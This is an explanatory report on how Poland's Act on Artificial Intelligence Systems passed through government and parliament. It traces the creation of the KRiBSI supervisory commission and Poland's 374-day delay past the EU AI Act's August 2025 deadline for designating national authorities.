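# How Poland's AI Systems Act became law, and the missed August 2025 deadline for naming national AI authorities

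## What the AI Act required by 2 August 2025, and how a Polish government bill becomes law

Poland enforces the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, through its Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems (the AI Systems Act). The Polish act is in force. Poland published it on 27 July 2026, six days short of a year after the EU's deadline for naming national AI authorities. The new authority, the Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji (Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, or KRiBSI), has started work. Its website carries news of a first meeting and pages for lodging complaints, and in September 2026 its chair spoke of the first complaints coming in, in an interview with the daily Rzeczpospolita, *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026).

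### Why a directly applicable law needed a Polish statute

An EU regulation applies directly in every Member State, unlike a directive, which each state must write into its own law. The duties of a company that sells an AI system in Poland therefore come from the AI Act itself, and the AI Systems Act has no chapter on them. But the AI Act does not specify which Polish office may inspect that company, who receives complaints about it, or which court hears its appeal against a fine.

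In the statement of reasons (*Uzasadnienie*) sent with the bill to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, the government argued that Poland needed legislation to assign new supervisory powers and to create procedures for handling complaints and deciding on fines. The Polish Constitution leaves little room for alternatives, because public authorities may act only on the basis of law, and only a statute may limit the freedom to do business.

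The AI Act sets out which breaches attract a fine and the maximum amounts. Poland's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), published in the Dziennik Ustaw (Journal of Laws), gives KRiBSI the power to impose those fines and sets the procedure. KRiBSI converts the euro amounts into złoty at the central bank's rate for 28 January of each year. A company facing a fine has 14 days to provide the data needed to calculate it, and must pay within 30 days of the decision becoming final. It has a month to appeal to the competition and consumer protection court in Warsaw. The act also makes it an offence to obstruct an inspection.

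According to the *Uzasadnienie*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs gave priority to the parts of the AI Act that already applied by 2 August 2025 and left the sectoral supervision of high-risk AI systems, in fields such as medicine and transport, to later legislation.

### What Article 70 required

Article 70 of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, requires each Member State to "establish or designate" at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A state may create new bodies or use existing ones, and there is no upper limit on their number.

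A notifying authority approves the organisations that assess high-risk AI systems before they reach the market, but it does not assess the systems itself. Once it has approved an organisation and informed the European Commission and the other Member States, the organisation counts as a "notified body" (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, research note for the European Parliament).

Once an AI system is on the market, a market surveillance authority can demand documents, evaluate the system and impose fines. It also handles complaints and incident reports, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national arrangements in July 2025. But the European Commission alone supervises the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie chatbots.

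Each state must also pick one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for the public and for authorities elsewhere in the EU. The AI Act says very little about what the role involves. KRiBSI is Poland's market surveillance authority and single point of contact. The February 2026 draft gave the notifying role to the Minister for Digital Affairs, as the think tank interface describes in *Building a centralised national AI authority*.

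Two requirements in Article 70 strongly influenced the Polish bill. The authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and they must have adequate money, staff and infrastructure. Their staff must include enough permanently available people who understand AI technology, data, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards. Article 70 sets no minimum budget or headcount, but each state must review these needs every year.

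The Polish government read both conditions strictly. It concluded that the minister responsible for digital affairs could not supervise AI systems, because the AI Act required a supervisor independent of the government administration. It also found no existing Polish body with the right legal status and staff, and it argued that splitting the work among several regulators would mean paying for a full range of experts at each.

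The wording of Article 70 clearly supports the argument from expertise. The argument from independence goes further than the wording, which concerns how an authority uses its powers and does not mention separation from a ministry. The same wording also covers notifying authorities, a role the draft left with a minister. Spain, which the government cited as a precedent for a new specialised institution, set up its AI agency as an autonomous body attached to a ministry, as interface notes. So there was room for honest disagreement about how separate the Polish authority had to be, and ministries made use of it.

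States then had to give the European Commission the names and tasks of their authorities and identify the single point of contact. By 2 August 2025 they also had to publish contact details and send the Commission a first report on the authorities' money and staff, with further reports every two years.

The duty to appoint the authorities carries no date of its own in Article 70. The date comes from Article 113, which fixes when each part of the AI Act starts to apply. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the original wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page reproduces, brought it into application in steps:

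| From | What started to apply under the original calendar |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on national authorities and notified bodies, general-purpose AI models, confidentiality and penalties (except fines on providers of general-purpose models) |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for many high-risk systems |
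| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI covered by EU product-safety legislation |

The bans applied six months before states had to have authorities to enforce them. The authorities were then to have a year before most of the rules applied. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the deadline for naming authorities. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* still gives 2 August 2025 as the deadline for both naming authorities and adopting national laws on penalties.

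### Announced, designated in law, able to act

People use "designated" loosely in this field, and a good deal of confusion about who met the deadline comes from that.

When a government announces an authority, for example by naming it in a draft law, companies learn which regulator to expect, but the announcement gives that regulator no powers. Poland had announced its plans before the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* counts it among 14 states whose plans were publicly accessible on 23 July 2025.

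A body is legally designated only when a binding act gives it the role. Luxembourg's government, for example, sent a bill to parliament months before the deadline, but parliament was still examining it on 2 August 2025.

Even then, the authority may be unable to act because nobody has appointed its members or its powers have not yet started. The article that makes KRiBSI Poland's market surveillance authority took effect two weeks after publication, but KRiBSI's powers to inspect and fine began only on 28 October 2026.

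Article 70 requires states to "establish or designate" their authorities and give them adequate staff and money. An announcement alone does not meet these requirements and, strictly, neither does a designation on paper. The European Commission's public list of contact points, *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, includes some whose national designation still awaits final adoption, marked with an asterisk, so being listed does not prove that a body has legal powers.

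### From a ministry's draft to the Journal of Laws

A Polish government bill goes through a long stage inside the government before it reaches parliament. The Council of Ministers' rules of procedure govern that stage, while the Constitution and the Sejm's rules govern what follows. The Constitution gives the Senate 30 days and the President 21 days to act on a bill, but no comparable limit stops ministries from delaying a draft while they argue over it.

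A government bill starts with an entry in the government's list of legislative work. The ministry that wants the bill submits a description of the problem, its proposed solution and a target date, and a team at the Prime Minister's Chancellery decides whether to admit it. An admitted bill gets a number and a public entry, and the ministry can proceed, but the bill's content is not yet settled. The AI bill was numbered UC71, where UC marks bills that carry out EU law.

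The ministry then circulates a draft with a statement of reasons and an assessment of costs and effects. It sends the draft to companies, associations and citizens for public consultation, to bodies such as the data protection office for their opinions, and to other ministries for interministerial arrangement (*uzgodnienia*). The other ministries' comments carry more weight. The sponsoring ministry can reject a company's suggestion as long as it responds, but it must try to resolve another minister's objection, often at a joint conference, by changing the text or persuading the minister. A record of any remaining disagreements accompanies the revised draft. If the text has changed a great deal, the ministry may have to circulate it again.

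A bill that implements EU law also goes to the Committee for European Affairs, a government body that coordinates Poland's EU policy. Its members consider an opinion on the bill's compatibility with EU law and decide whether the draft does what the EU requires. They can accept the draft or ask for changes. An accepted draft moves on to the Standing Committee of the Council of Ministers.

The Standing Committee receives the draft and the record of disagreements, and senior members of the government decide the disputes that the sponsoring ministry could not settle. They can recommend the draft to the cabinet, attach conditions or send it back. According to interface, the Ministry of Digital Affairs brought two competing versions of UC71 to this committee, and the cheaper one went forward.

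The draft then goes to the legal commission at the Government Legislation Centre, the office that checks the government's legal texts. Lawyers from the Centre and the ministries go through it article by article, correcting references and wording and checking for conflicts with other statutes. They are not supposed to reopen the policy. The corrected text goes to the Council of Ministers, which adopts the bill or returns it for more work. Once the Council has adopted it, the Prime Minister sends it to the Sejm with the statement of reasons and, as the Constitution requires, an account of what it will cost.

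The Sejm considers a bill in three readings. At the first reading, held in committee or before the full chamber, deputies debate the bill's general principles. A committee then works through the text and reports back. At the second reading, the full chamber debates the committee's version and deputies can propose amendments, which usually sends the bill back to committee. At the third reading, deputies vote on the amendments and on the bill as a whole. The bill passes by a simple majority if at least half of the 460 deputies are present.

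The Speaker then passes the adopted text to the Senate, the upper house, which has 30 days to accept, amend or reject it. If the Senate takes no decision in that time, the text stands as the Sejm adopted it. Any amendments go back to a Sejm committee, which recommends how to vote on each. The committee's report on the AI bill, the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii* (2026), also lists amendments that deputies could vote on together. The Sejm makes the final decision, but it needs an absolute majority to reject an amendment. Otherwise the amendment becomes part of the law.

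A Polish statute is dated to the day the Sejm finished work on it, so a vote on Senate amendments changes the date. The text the Sejm sent to the Senate, *Ustawa z dnia 11 czerwca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), is therefore dated 11 June, while the final version is dated 3 July.

The President has 21 days to sign the statute. The President can instead ask the Constitutional Tribunal to review it, or veto it by returning it to the Sejm, which can override the veto with a three-fifths majority. The Prime Minister publishes a signed statute in the Journal of Laws through the Government Legislation Centre. It takes effect 14 days after publication unless it sets another date. The AI Systems Act allowed three months for its chapters on inspections, proceedings and fines.

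## The government stage, from October 2024 to March 2026

The government's Committee for European Affairs considered the bill in July 2025. By 2 August, the Ministry of Digital Affairs had not yet submitted it to the next government committee, the Standing Committee. The cabinet had not voted on the bill, and parliament had not received it. The ministry finished a new draft for the Standing Committee on 2 September.

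The government stage took 531 days from the opening of the first public consultation to the cabinet's vote, 290 of them before the EU deadline and 241 after it.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2024 | First public consultation opens | |
| 15 November 2024 | Consultation closes | 30 |
| 10 February 2025 | Second draft | 87 |
| 24 June 2025 | Ministry replies to comments on the second draft | 134 |
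| 2 September 2025 | Draft for the Standing Committee, after the Committee for European Affairs in July | 70 |
| 12 February 2026 | Standing Committee approves the bill | 163 |
| 23 February 2026 | Ministry sends the bill to the legal commission | 11 |
| 31 March 2026 | Council of Ministers adopts the bill | 36 |

The longest step, the one before the Standing Committee's approval, coincided with a dispute between the Ministry of Digital Affairs and the Ministry of Finance over KRiBSI's office and budget. The dispute lengthened the delay but did not cause Poland to miss the August 2025 deadline, because the Ministry of Finance sent its objection in September. The steps from the cabinet's vote to publication took 118 days. To meet the deadline at that pace, the cabinet would have had to adopt the bill by early April 2025, when the Ministry of Digital Affairs was still working on the comments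 on its second draft.

### Two drafts and two rounds of comments

In April 2024, before the AI Act entered into force, the ministry spent three weeks collecting views on how Poland should enforce it. The government later told the Sejm, in the bill's statement of reasons, that a large majority of respondents wanted a new supervisory body. But the ministry did not finish its first draft until 15 October. Part of the delay is understandable, since the EU published the final text of the AI Act only in July. Still, the ministry had left nine and a half months for the bill to pass through every stage before the August 2025 deadline.

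The Polish Chamber of Commerce (Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza) gave the first draft a negative opinion in *Opinia Krajowej Izby Gospodarczej do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), calling it ill-suited to the market and to the work needed in the coming years. The technology chamber PIIT complained in *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2024) that the ministry had assembled the draft from fragments of laws on several regulated markets and then added references to yet more statutes. PIIT's comments date from 13 November 2024 and already use the number UC71, so the bill was on the government's list of legislative work by then.

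The ministry produced a second draft on 10 February 2025 and again consulted other ministries, public bodies and the public. This second consultation explains much of the time up to 24 June. The draft still needed basic corrections. IAB Polska, which represents internet advertising companies, found a provision that broke off mid-phrase, apparently left over from an earlier version. The ministry corrected it and noted the change in its replies (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, *Tabela uwag do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)*).

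Several groups wanted a say in KRiBSI's decisions. In its *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2025), the chamber PIIT asked for KRiBSI members nominated by business, science and non-governmental organisations. It doubted that the planned Social Council, whose opinions do not bind KRiBSI, could do the same job, and pointed out that nobody had ever appointed a similar council under the data protection statute. The ombudsman for small and medium-sized businesses also wanted a seat. The ministry instead reduced the number of ordinary members to four, alongside the chair and two deputies. Under the final act, the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators each choose one of the four. Business chambers, the small-business ombudsman and the Children's Ombudsman may nominate candidates for the Social Council.

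Companies had more success with the rules on inspections. IAB Polska objected to a provision that could have given inspectors access to customers' content stored in the cloud, and the ministry partly accepted the objection and revised the article. The ministry also dropped a deadline for reporting serious incidents. But it refused a request from the employers' organisation Pracodawcy RP to specify which audits and tests AI providers must carry out, because it did not want to add duties to those in the AI Act.

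Employers also objected to a clause in the bill on general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission supervises. In its *Uwagi do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)* (2025), the employers' confederation Konfederacja Lewiatan asked the ministry to delete or clarify the clause. The final act still has a clause on these models, which applies the act's provisions on AI systems to them unless the act provides otherwise.

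Some of the most awkward comments came from state bodies. The office that supervises medicines and medical devices also wanted to supervise AI in medical devices. It warned that otherwise Poland would be the only EU country to separate the two tasks, and manufacturers would have to report the same incident to two authorities. The ministry postponed the decision until its later work on high-risk systems, but parliament eventually gave the office a role in approving the organisations that certify such devices.

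The medicines office also repeated an earlier objection from the Prime Minister's Chancellery, which did not accept that Poland lacked a body with the right legal status. The Chancellery had named the data protection, competition and telecoms regulators as comparable institutions and asked the ministry to reconsider whether one of them could do the work. The ministry went ahead without settling these doubts about a new institution, which predated its dispute with the Ministry of Finance.

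On 24 June Standerski (2025), a secretary of state at the ministry, told commenters in writing that the ministry had accepted or "explained" most of their points. The trade union Solidarność had wanted employers to tell workers how AI systems affect their pay and assessment. The ministry marked the union's proposals as explained but left them out of the bill.

Standerski also promised that the bill would go to the next stage without delay, but the next draft took ten weeks. The Committee for European Affairs accounts for some of that time, but it is unclear why the ministry needed until September to prepare a text for the Standing Committee when the EU deadline was 2 August.

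### The dispute over a separate office

The ministry's draft of 2 September 2025 gave KRiBSI its own office, the Bureau. KRiBSI's members would make the decisions, and the Bureau, funded directly from the state budget, would handle daily enforcement. The ministry argued that this would protect KRiBSI's independence and let it build the expertise that the AI Act requires. Poland has few people who know AI, law and cybersecurity, and the ministry feared that several regulators would compete for the same specialists.

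The ministry also wanted the Bureau to be able to hire on near-market terms, so it kept the Bureau's staff outside the civil service. The Head of the Civil Service had objected before the summer, arguing that KRiBSI would do ordinary official work, such as issuing decisions and helping to draft laws, and that civil service rules on open recruitment and ethics would help protect its independence.

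The Ministry of Finance objected on 19 September. According to interface, the ministry argued that the AI Act does not require a new unit of the state budget and that the case for one was weak. It suggested giving the work to a unit within the Ministry of Digital Affairs, and mentioned the Digital Poland Projects Centre, which already answers to the digital minister, as a cheaper model. On 4 November the Ministry of Finance instead proposed placing KRiBSI within the Office of Electronic Communications, the telecoms regulator.

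The Ministry of Finance was right about the AI Act, but its first suggestion would have done little for independence because it put the work under a minister. The telecoms regulator was a better option for independence, and the Prime Minister's Chancellery had already named it as a possible home for the work. The regulator would have had to recruit AI specialists too, so the savings would have come mainly from sharing offices and administration. The Ministry of Digital Affairs had a good argument for putting the experts in one place, but that argument did not show that a new office was needed.

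On 18 November the Ministry of Digital Affairs sent the Standing Committee two versions of the bill. One kept the Bureau as a separate body with its own legal personality, while the other abolished it and had the ministry serve KRiBSI directly. The second version was chosen. The ministry submitted a new text on 28 January 2026, and the Standing Committee approved the bill on 12 February.

The letters between the ministries explain why the bill made little progress from September to mid-November, but not why another 71 days passed between the submission of the two versions and the new text. The committee may have been slow to choose a version, or the ministry slow to redraft.

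### KRiBSI's place inside the ministry

The government had ruled out the digital minister as supervisor over concerns about independence, but under the compromise the minister's employees inspect AI systems for KRiBSI. Because KRiBSI can fine public bodies as well as companies, those employees may have to inspect an agency that their own minister oversees.

The government answered this objection with legal safeguards. In the version published as Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the chair, deputies, members and ministry employees are independent when they work for KRiBSI. KRiBSI can authorise those employees to do much of its work, but it must itself decide whether someone has broken the law. The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and a formula in the act sets the salaries of the chair and deputies. The chair, deputies and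 staff may not work for the companies they supervise or own shares in them.

KRiBSI's chair has limited control over the staff. The January 2026 draft gave the chair sole authority over personnel matters in the ministry unit that serves KRiBSI. After further comments from within the government, the February draft returned those powers to the ministry's director general, who runs its administration, and required only "cooperation" with the chair. The final act keeps this arrangement. The government maintained that the unit's employees would answer to the chair, but the chair cannot decide alone whom to hire or promote.

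interface considers it an open question whether the safeguards will work. They do offer real protection against a minister who wants to dictate the outcome of a case, because the minister has no vote in KRiBSI and its members cannot hand the decision to ministry staff. They offer less protection against slower forms of pressure, such as leaving posts empty. A separate Bureau would have reduced that risk, and so, probably, would a place inside the telecoms regulator. The Head of the Civil Service, on the other hand, got most of what the office had asked for, since civil service law now covers much of the staff.

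### What the compromise saved

In September 2025 the ministry estimated that its plan would cost PLN 448.15 million (about €105 million) over ten years. KRiBSI and the Bureau would have received PLN 43.6 million a year from 2027, and the Bureau would have had 100 staff by then. The February 2026 version cut the cost by 38%, to about PLN 278 million (€65 million), and the planned staff for 2027 by 30%, to 70.

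The staff figures may not cover exactly the same jobs. interface describes the 70 as expert posts, and the ministry can use its existing administration for some support work that a separate office would have had to pay for.

Article 126 of the final act limits spending to PLN 9.30 million in 2026 and PLN 23.74 million in 2027. The limit then rises every year to PLN 29.68 million in 2035. The ten annual limits add up to PLN 247.79 million.

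The apparent further cut of PLN 30 million after February probably arises because the two totals cover different periods. Polish impact assessments normally count the year a law takes effect as year zero and then show ten more years, while Article 126 covers only ten years in total. Its limits grow by about 3% a year from 2028, so adding 2036 would add roughly PLN 30.6 million. That would bring the total to about PLN 278.4 million, almost exactly the February estimate.

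The September figure fits the same pattern, with ten years at PLN 43.6 million (PLN 436 million in total) and the remaining PLN 12.15 million for a shorter first year. If the ministry counted this way, its original plan would have cost about PLN 404.6 million from 2026 to 2035, and the final act allows 39% less for the same ten years. The difference is largest at the start. In 2027, KRiBSI's first full year, the limit is 46% below the September plan.

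If KRiBSI's spending threatens to exceed the limit for a year, its chair has to cut the cost of its work, for instance by postponing some tasks. The digital minister monitors the spending and must also act if KRiBSI lacks the staff or equipment that Article 70 of the AI Act requires, but Article 126 makes no exception to the limits in that case. A serious shortage might therefore force the government to find savings elsewhere in KRiBSI's work or ask parliament to change the Polish act.

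### A wider bill reaches the cabinet

The bill grew in scope during this stage, and its budget was reduced. According to its statement of reasons, the February 2025 draft provided for fines only for breaches of Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain AI practices (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2025). The ministry was prioritising the rules that applied first, and it told Solidarność that it would consider rules on high-risk systems later, before August 2026.

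The bill that went to parliament let KRiBSI impose fines for breaches of the AI Act generally. The government cited the AI Act's calendar as the reason. The delay had made the narrower version, which covered only the bans, much less useful. By the end of March 2026, most of the remaining rules were only four months away under the original calendar, so that version would soon have needed amending.

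Although the government had widened other parts of the bill, it still left out the sectoral supervision of high-risk systems. At first it had been waiting for the European Commission's guidelines on these systems, and then the Digital Omnibus put the rules themselves in doubt. The bill therefore gave KRiBSI a general power to impose fines before the government had decided which other authorities would work alongside it.

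The last steps were quick by comparison. The ministry sent the bill to the legal commission 11 days after the Standing Committee approved it, and the Council of Ministers adopted it on 31 March 2026, the last day of the quarter in which interface had expected the vote. The head of the data protection authority, Wróblewski (2026), then wrote to the Sejm's administration about the bill's effect on the authority's powers and independence, so the dispute over the division of supervisory powers continued in parliament.

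## Parliament, signature and the start of the new authority

The government submitted the AI bill to the Sejm on 9 April 2026 as print 2443, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems was introduced to Sejm (No. 2443)* (2026). The Sejm passed it on 11 June by 421 votes to 3, with 18 abstentions. Deputies were much more divided over individual provisions, especially those on choosing KRiBSI's leaders and on its inspectors' powers.

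### Nine weeks in the Sejm

The bill had its first reading on 29 April. The Sejm then referred it to the digital affairs committee, which met on 13 and 28 May, according to the Sejm's *Sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii o rządowym projekcie ustawy* (2026). The committee's chair, Bartłomiej Pejo, belongs to Konfederacja, a right-wing opposition party that campaigns against regulation. A subcommittee on AI led by Grzegorz Napieralski of the Civic Coalition, the largest governing party, did most of the detailed work.

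Napieralski described that work to the full chamber at the second reading on 10 June (Sejm, 2026). The subcommittee considered 33 amendments on 13 and 14 May, adopting all 13 from the Civic Coalition and 6 of Konfederacja's 20. In the full committee on 28 May, Law and Justice (PiS), the largest opposition party, won approval for three of its five amendments. It brought back the other two as minority motions, which let deputies put proposals rejected in committee to the whole Sejm.

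No major party opposed the bill as such. Speaking ten months after the EU deadline, Napieralski called it necessary if Poland wanted to lead in AI, and thanked the ministry for preparing it quickly. The agrarian PSL, another governing party, supported the bill but noted it did not yet cover everything to do with high-risk systems. Joanna Wicha spoke for Lewica (the Left), which runs the digital ministry. She welcomed the right to complain to KRiBSI and said no one should ever lose a job, a benefit or a loan because of a computer's decision alone.

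Piotr Uściński of PiS also called the bill important, but said it left people in a partial "regulatory vacuum" on high-risk systems in health, recruitment and education. The EU has since postponed its rules on these systems, so the gap has mattered less than he feared.

Pejo agreed that Poland needed the law but accused the government of adding national rules to the EU's. He reminded deputies that Prime Minister Donald Tusk had promised to implement EU law without such additions. Konfederacja tabled 13 amendments at the second reading, and Lewica tabled six.

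The committee considered all 19 amendments the same day. Its *Dodatkowe sprawozdanie Komisji Cyfryzacji, Innowacyjności i Nowoczesnych Technologii o rządowym projekcie ustawy* (Sejm, 2026) recommended adopting Lewica's six and rejecting Konfederacja's 13. The Sejm followed this advice in every vote on 11 June. According to the Sejm (2026) transcript, eleven of Konfederacja's amendments received between 198 and 205 votes, far more than the party has deputies, and lost by margins of 24 to 39 votes. Most of the deputies who backed them must then have voted for the bill as a whole, since only 21 voted against it or abstained.

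### Who chooses KRiBSI's leaders

The bill let the Sejm appoint KRiBSI's chair by an ordinary majority with the Senate's consent. PiS wanted a three-fifths majority. Uściński said his party did not trust the government's nominations, and that a political chair could then choose two political deputies. Napieralski replied that AI had nothing to do with party politics and asked the opposition for trust.

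The Sejm rejected the PiS motion by 227 votes to 204, with one abstention. With the same number of deputies voting, a candidate would have needed 260 votes under the three-fifths rule, 33 more than the majority that defeated the motion. PiS was asking for a real check on the governing majority, and Napieralski's appeal for trust offered no alternative. But the rule would also have let the opposition keep the post empty. That risk was greatest for the first appointment, because after that an outgoing chair stays in office until the Sejm appoints a successor.

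Lewica's amendment made the appointment of a chair harder to block. The Senate has one month to decide, and if it does not decide in that time, it is treated as having consented. The amendment passed by 239 votes to 199. The Senate later added the same rule for removing a chair.

The two sides differed less over how to choose the chair's deputies. Uściński complained that the panel selecting candidates depended entirely on the chair. PiS proposed a panel of five, with one place each for the chair, the Social Council, the data protection authority, the Polish Academy of Sciences and the Commissioner for Human Rights. Lewica proposed the same panel, but with the Commissioner's place going to the chair. The PiS version lost by 227 votes to 205, and Lewica's passed by 410 to 1. The chair's side therefore cannot outvote the other three members, but the chair still makes the final choice from a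 shortlist of up to three candidates.

### Fines, inspections and AI models

Under the final act, KRiBSI can cut a fine by 10% to 50% if the company takes corrective action within three months of receiving the decision. Konfederacja wanted to allow cuts of up to 90%, except where the breach had caused death or serious injury. A company fined PLN 1 million could then have paid as little as PLN 100,000, instead of PLN 500,000. A larger discount gives companies more reason to fix a fault once they have been fined, but it also weakens their incentive to act earlier. The Sejm rejected the change by 237 votes to 198.

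The bill also allowed a company to reach a settlement with KRiBSI and receive a lower penalty. Uściński of PiS liked the idea but wanted safeguards against corruption in the negotiations. None of the 19 amendments at the second reading dealt with this.

Konfederacja also tried to restrict inspectors' access to computer systems and cloud storage to data that was "absolutely necessary" for assessing the risk from an AI system. Internet advertisers had already persuaded the ministry to revise the rules on cloud data, and deputies voted 237 to 203 against going further. Another amendment would have given companies a month, instead of a week, to challenge KRiBSI's procedural orders in court. It failed by 233 votes to 203. Companies have a month to appeal against a fine, but only a week to challenge a procedural order, such as a refusal to let them pay the fine in instalments.

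Employers had criticised the clause on general-purpose AI models during the consultations, but deputies rejected two attempts to change it. Only 76 voted to delete it, while 128 abstained. A milder amendment, which would have limited the clause to what the AI Act provides, failed by 202 votes to 231.

### The data protection authority and medical devices

The act as published in Dziennik Ustaw gives a limited role to the data protection authority, which had written to the Sejm's administration about the bill in April. The authority names one member of the panel that selects KRiBSI's deputies but, unlike four other regulators, does not fill a seat in KRiBSI. The act requires the two bodies to cooperate, particularly on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under supervision.

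KRiBSI may also gain more influence because the Polish act lets its chair decide which of the country's institutions go on the list of public bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the EU AI Act. These bodies can demand documents about high-risk systems.

A Lewica amendment, passed by 420 votes to 1, made the medicines and medical devices office responsible for notifying the organisations that certify medical devices containing AI. The act has a separate chapter on a general notifying authority for other products. The February draft had given that role to the Minister for Digital Affairs, and the final act's rules on conflicts of interest still refer to organisations supervised by KRiBSI and that minister.

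### The Senate and the President

The Senate took 14 of the 30 days it had and adopted 25 amendments on 25 June. Many only tidied the text; the first, for example, deletes the word "statutory" (Senat, 2026).

On 3 July the Sejm voted on whether to reject the amendments. At most one deputy voted to reject each of the first 24, according to the Sejm (2026) transcript. But the Sejm rejected the last one by 405 votes to 13, with 17 abstentions, as its committee had advised. That amendment would have reworded parts of what was then Article 126. Judging by the later renumbering, this is now Article 125, which sets the deadlines for appointing KRiBSI's first chair and holding its first meeting.

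President Karol Nawrocki signed the act in July, and it was published in the Journal of Laws on 27 July as item 1003. In June, 421 deputies had voted for the act, far more than the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto, so a veto would probably have failed if they had voted the same way again.

### Powers in three steps

Article 127 spread the start of the act over three months:

| From | What started to apply |
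|---|---|
| 28 July 2026 | The digital minister's duty to set up the ministry unit that serves KRiBSI |
| 11 August 2026 | KRiBSI's designation as market surveillance authority and single point of contact, the rules on its membership, and the chapter on the notifying authority |
| 28 October 2026 | Inspections, infringement proceedings, fines, individual opinions and changes to other statutes |

The medical devices office took on its new role only on 28 October, because that role comes from a change to another statute. When KRiBSI's chair spoke in September about the first complaints, KRiBSI could collect them but could not yet open infringement proceedings.

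The individual opinions may matter as much to companies as the fines. For PLN 150 (about €35), a company can describe its situation, explain how it interprets the law and ask KRiBSI whether that interpretation is correct. KRiBSI has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complex cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's interpretation legally counts as KRiBSI's opinion. An opinion binds KRiBSI in the case it covers, and following it cannot harm the company even if KRiBSI later changes its position.

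This is generous to companies but demanding for a new office with a reduced budget. Each company can apply only once every 30 days, but the act doesn't limit the total number of applications. If KRiBSI falls behind, it could be bound by interpretations that nobody there has checked. For an ordinary application filed on 28 October, the deadline was 27 November.

KRiBSI has no power over AI used in national defence or in the national security work of the secret services, because the act does not apply to these areas. The Prime Minister, or the minister who coordinates the secret services, checks how those services use AI.

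### The first chair

Under Article 125, the Sejm had two months from 11 August, until 11 October, to appoint a chair with the Senate's consent. The chair had three months from the same date, until 11 November, to call the first meeting.

The Sejm changed its rules on 4 September, ahead of the appointment. Meanwhile, 22 civil society groups appealed for an open selection. They had a good argument, because the act requires an open competition for KRiBSI's two deputies but not for the chair, who has more power. The deputies' competition must have a public notice, at least 21 days for applications and a published result. An open call for the chair would only just have fit within two months, since the Senate could take up to a month to consent.

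After a hearing on 15 September, the Sejm appointed Pamela Krzypkowska on 18 September, 38 days after the main part of the act took effect. The Senate consented to the appointment. If it had let its full month run out, the appointment would have missed the deadline by about a week.

Krzypkowska had headed the Ministry of Digital Affairs department that the government listed as the contact for the bill, so she already knew the act well when she had to apply it. But KRiBSI also relies on the ministry's staff, so its chair and inspectors now come from the same institution. The act requires the chair to have a strong record in AI and at least three years of management experience in the digital sector, and forbids party membership. It does not require a break between working for the ministry and leading KRiBSI.

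The chair has stronger protection once in office. The Sejm and Senate can remove a chair before the end of the five-year term only for reasons the act lists, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a breach of conflict-of-interest rules, and not for an unpopular decision. In a conflict-of-interest case, the Social Council must request the removal. If a chair dies or loses the post, however, the digital minister chooses which deputy takes over until the Sejm appoints a successor.

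KRiBSI has since held its first meeting, but its early decisions depend heavily on other regulators. It has seven seats and needs five members present to pass a resolution, including any decision on a fine. The deputies could not be in place at the start because the chair has to appoint them after a competition, and the selection panel needs a representative of the Social Council. Until they take office, KRiBSI has only the chair and the four members the other regulators choose. These four receive no pay for the work, and if one of them is absent, KRiBSI cannot pass a resolution.

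### Fast in parliament, slow in government

The steps after the cabinet's vote took 118 days:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Cabinet adopts the bill | |
| 9 April | Government submits it to the Sejm | 9 |
| 29 April | First reading | 20 |
| 28 May | Committee finishes its main work | 29 |
| 10 June | Second reading | 13 |
| 11 June | Sejm passes the bill | 1 |
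| 25 June | Senate adopts 25 amendments | 14 |
| 3 July | Sejm decides on the amendments | 8 |
| 27 July | Publication | 24 |

The government stage took up 82% of the 649 days from the first public consultation to the act's publication. The Sejm and Senate together needed only 85 days, from 9 April to 3 July, though their task was somewhat easier because the ministries had already settled their main disputes over the text. That was less than the 93 days between the act's publication and the start of KRiBSI's enforcement powers.

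## What missing the deadline meant, and where Poland stands among Member States

KRiBSI's legal designation took effect on 11 August 2026, 374 days after the EU deadline, and it gained its first power to fine on 28 October 2026, 452 days after the deadline.

Poland failed in its duty to designate authorities for 374 days. The 452 days from the deadline until a Polish authority could issue fines matter more to someone with a complaint. The AI Act's bans started to apply on 2 February 2025, 633 days before a Polish authority could fine a company for breaking them.

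Poland's delay is shorter if counted from 2 August 2026, when the AI Act's chapter on market surveillance, which includes the right to complain to an authority, started to apply. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the European Commission announced it would start enforcing the bans at the same stage. By this count, KRiBSI's power to fine came 87 days late. But the AI Act's rules on penalties had already applied for a year by 2 August 2026, and Poland should have had its own fines ready.

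### An employer in September 2025

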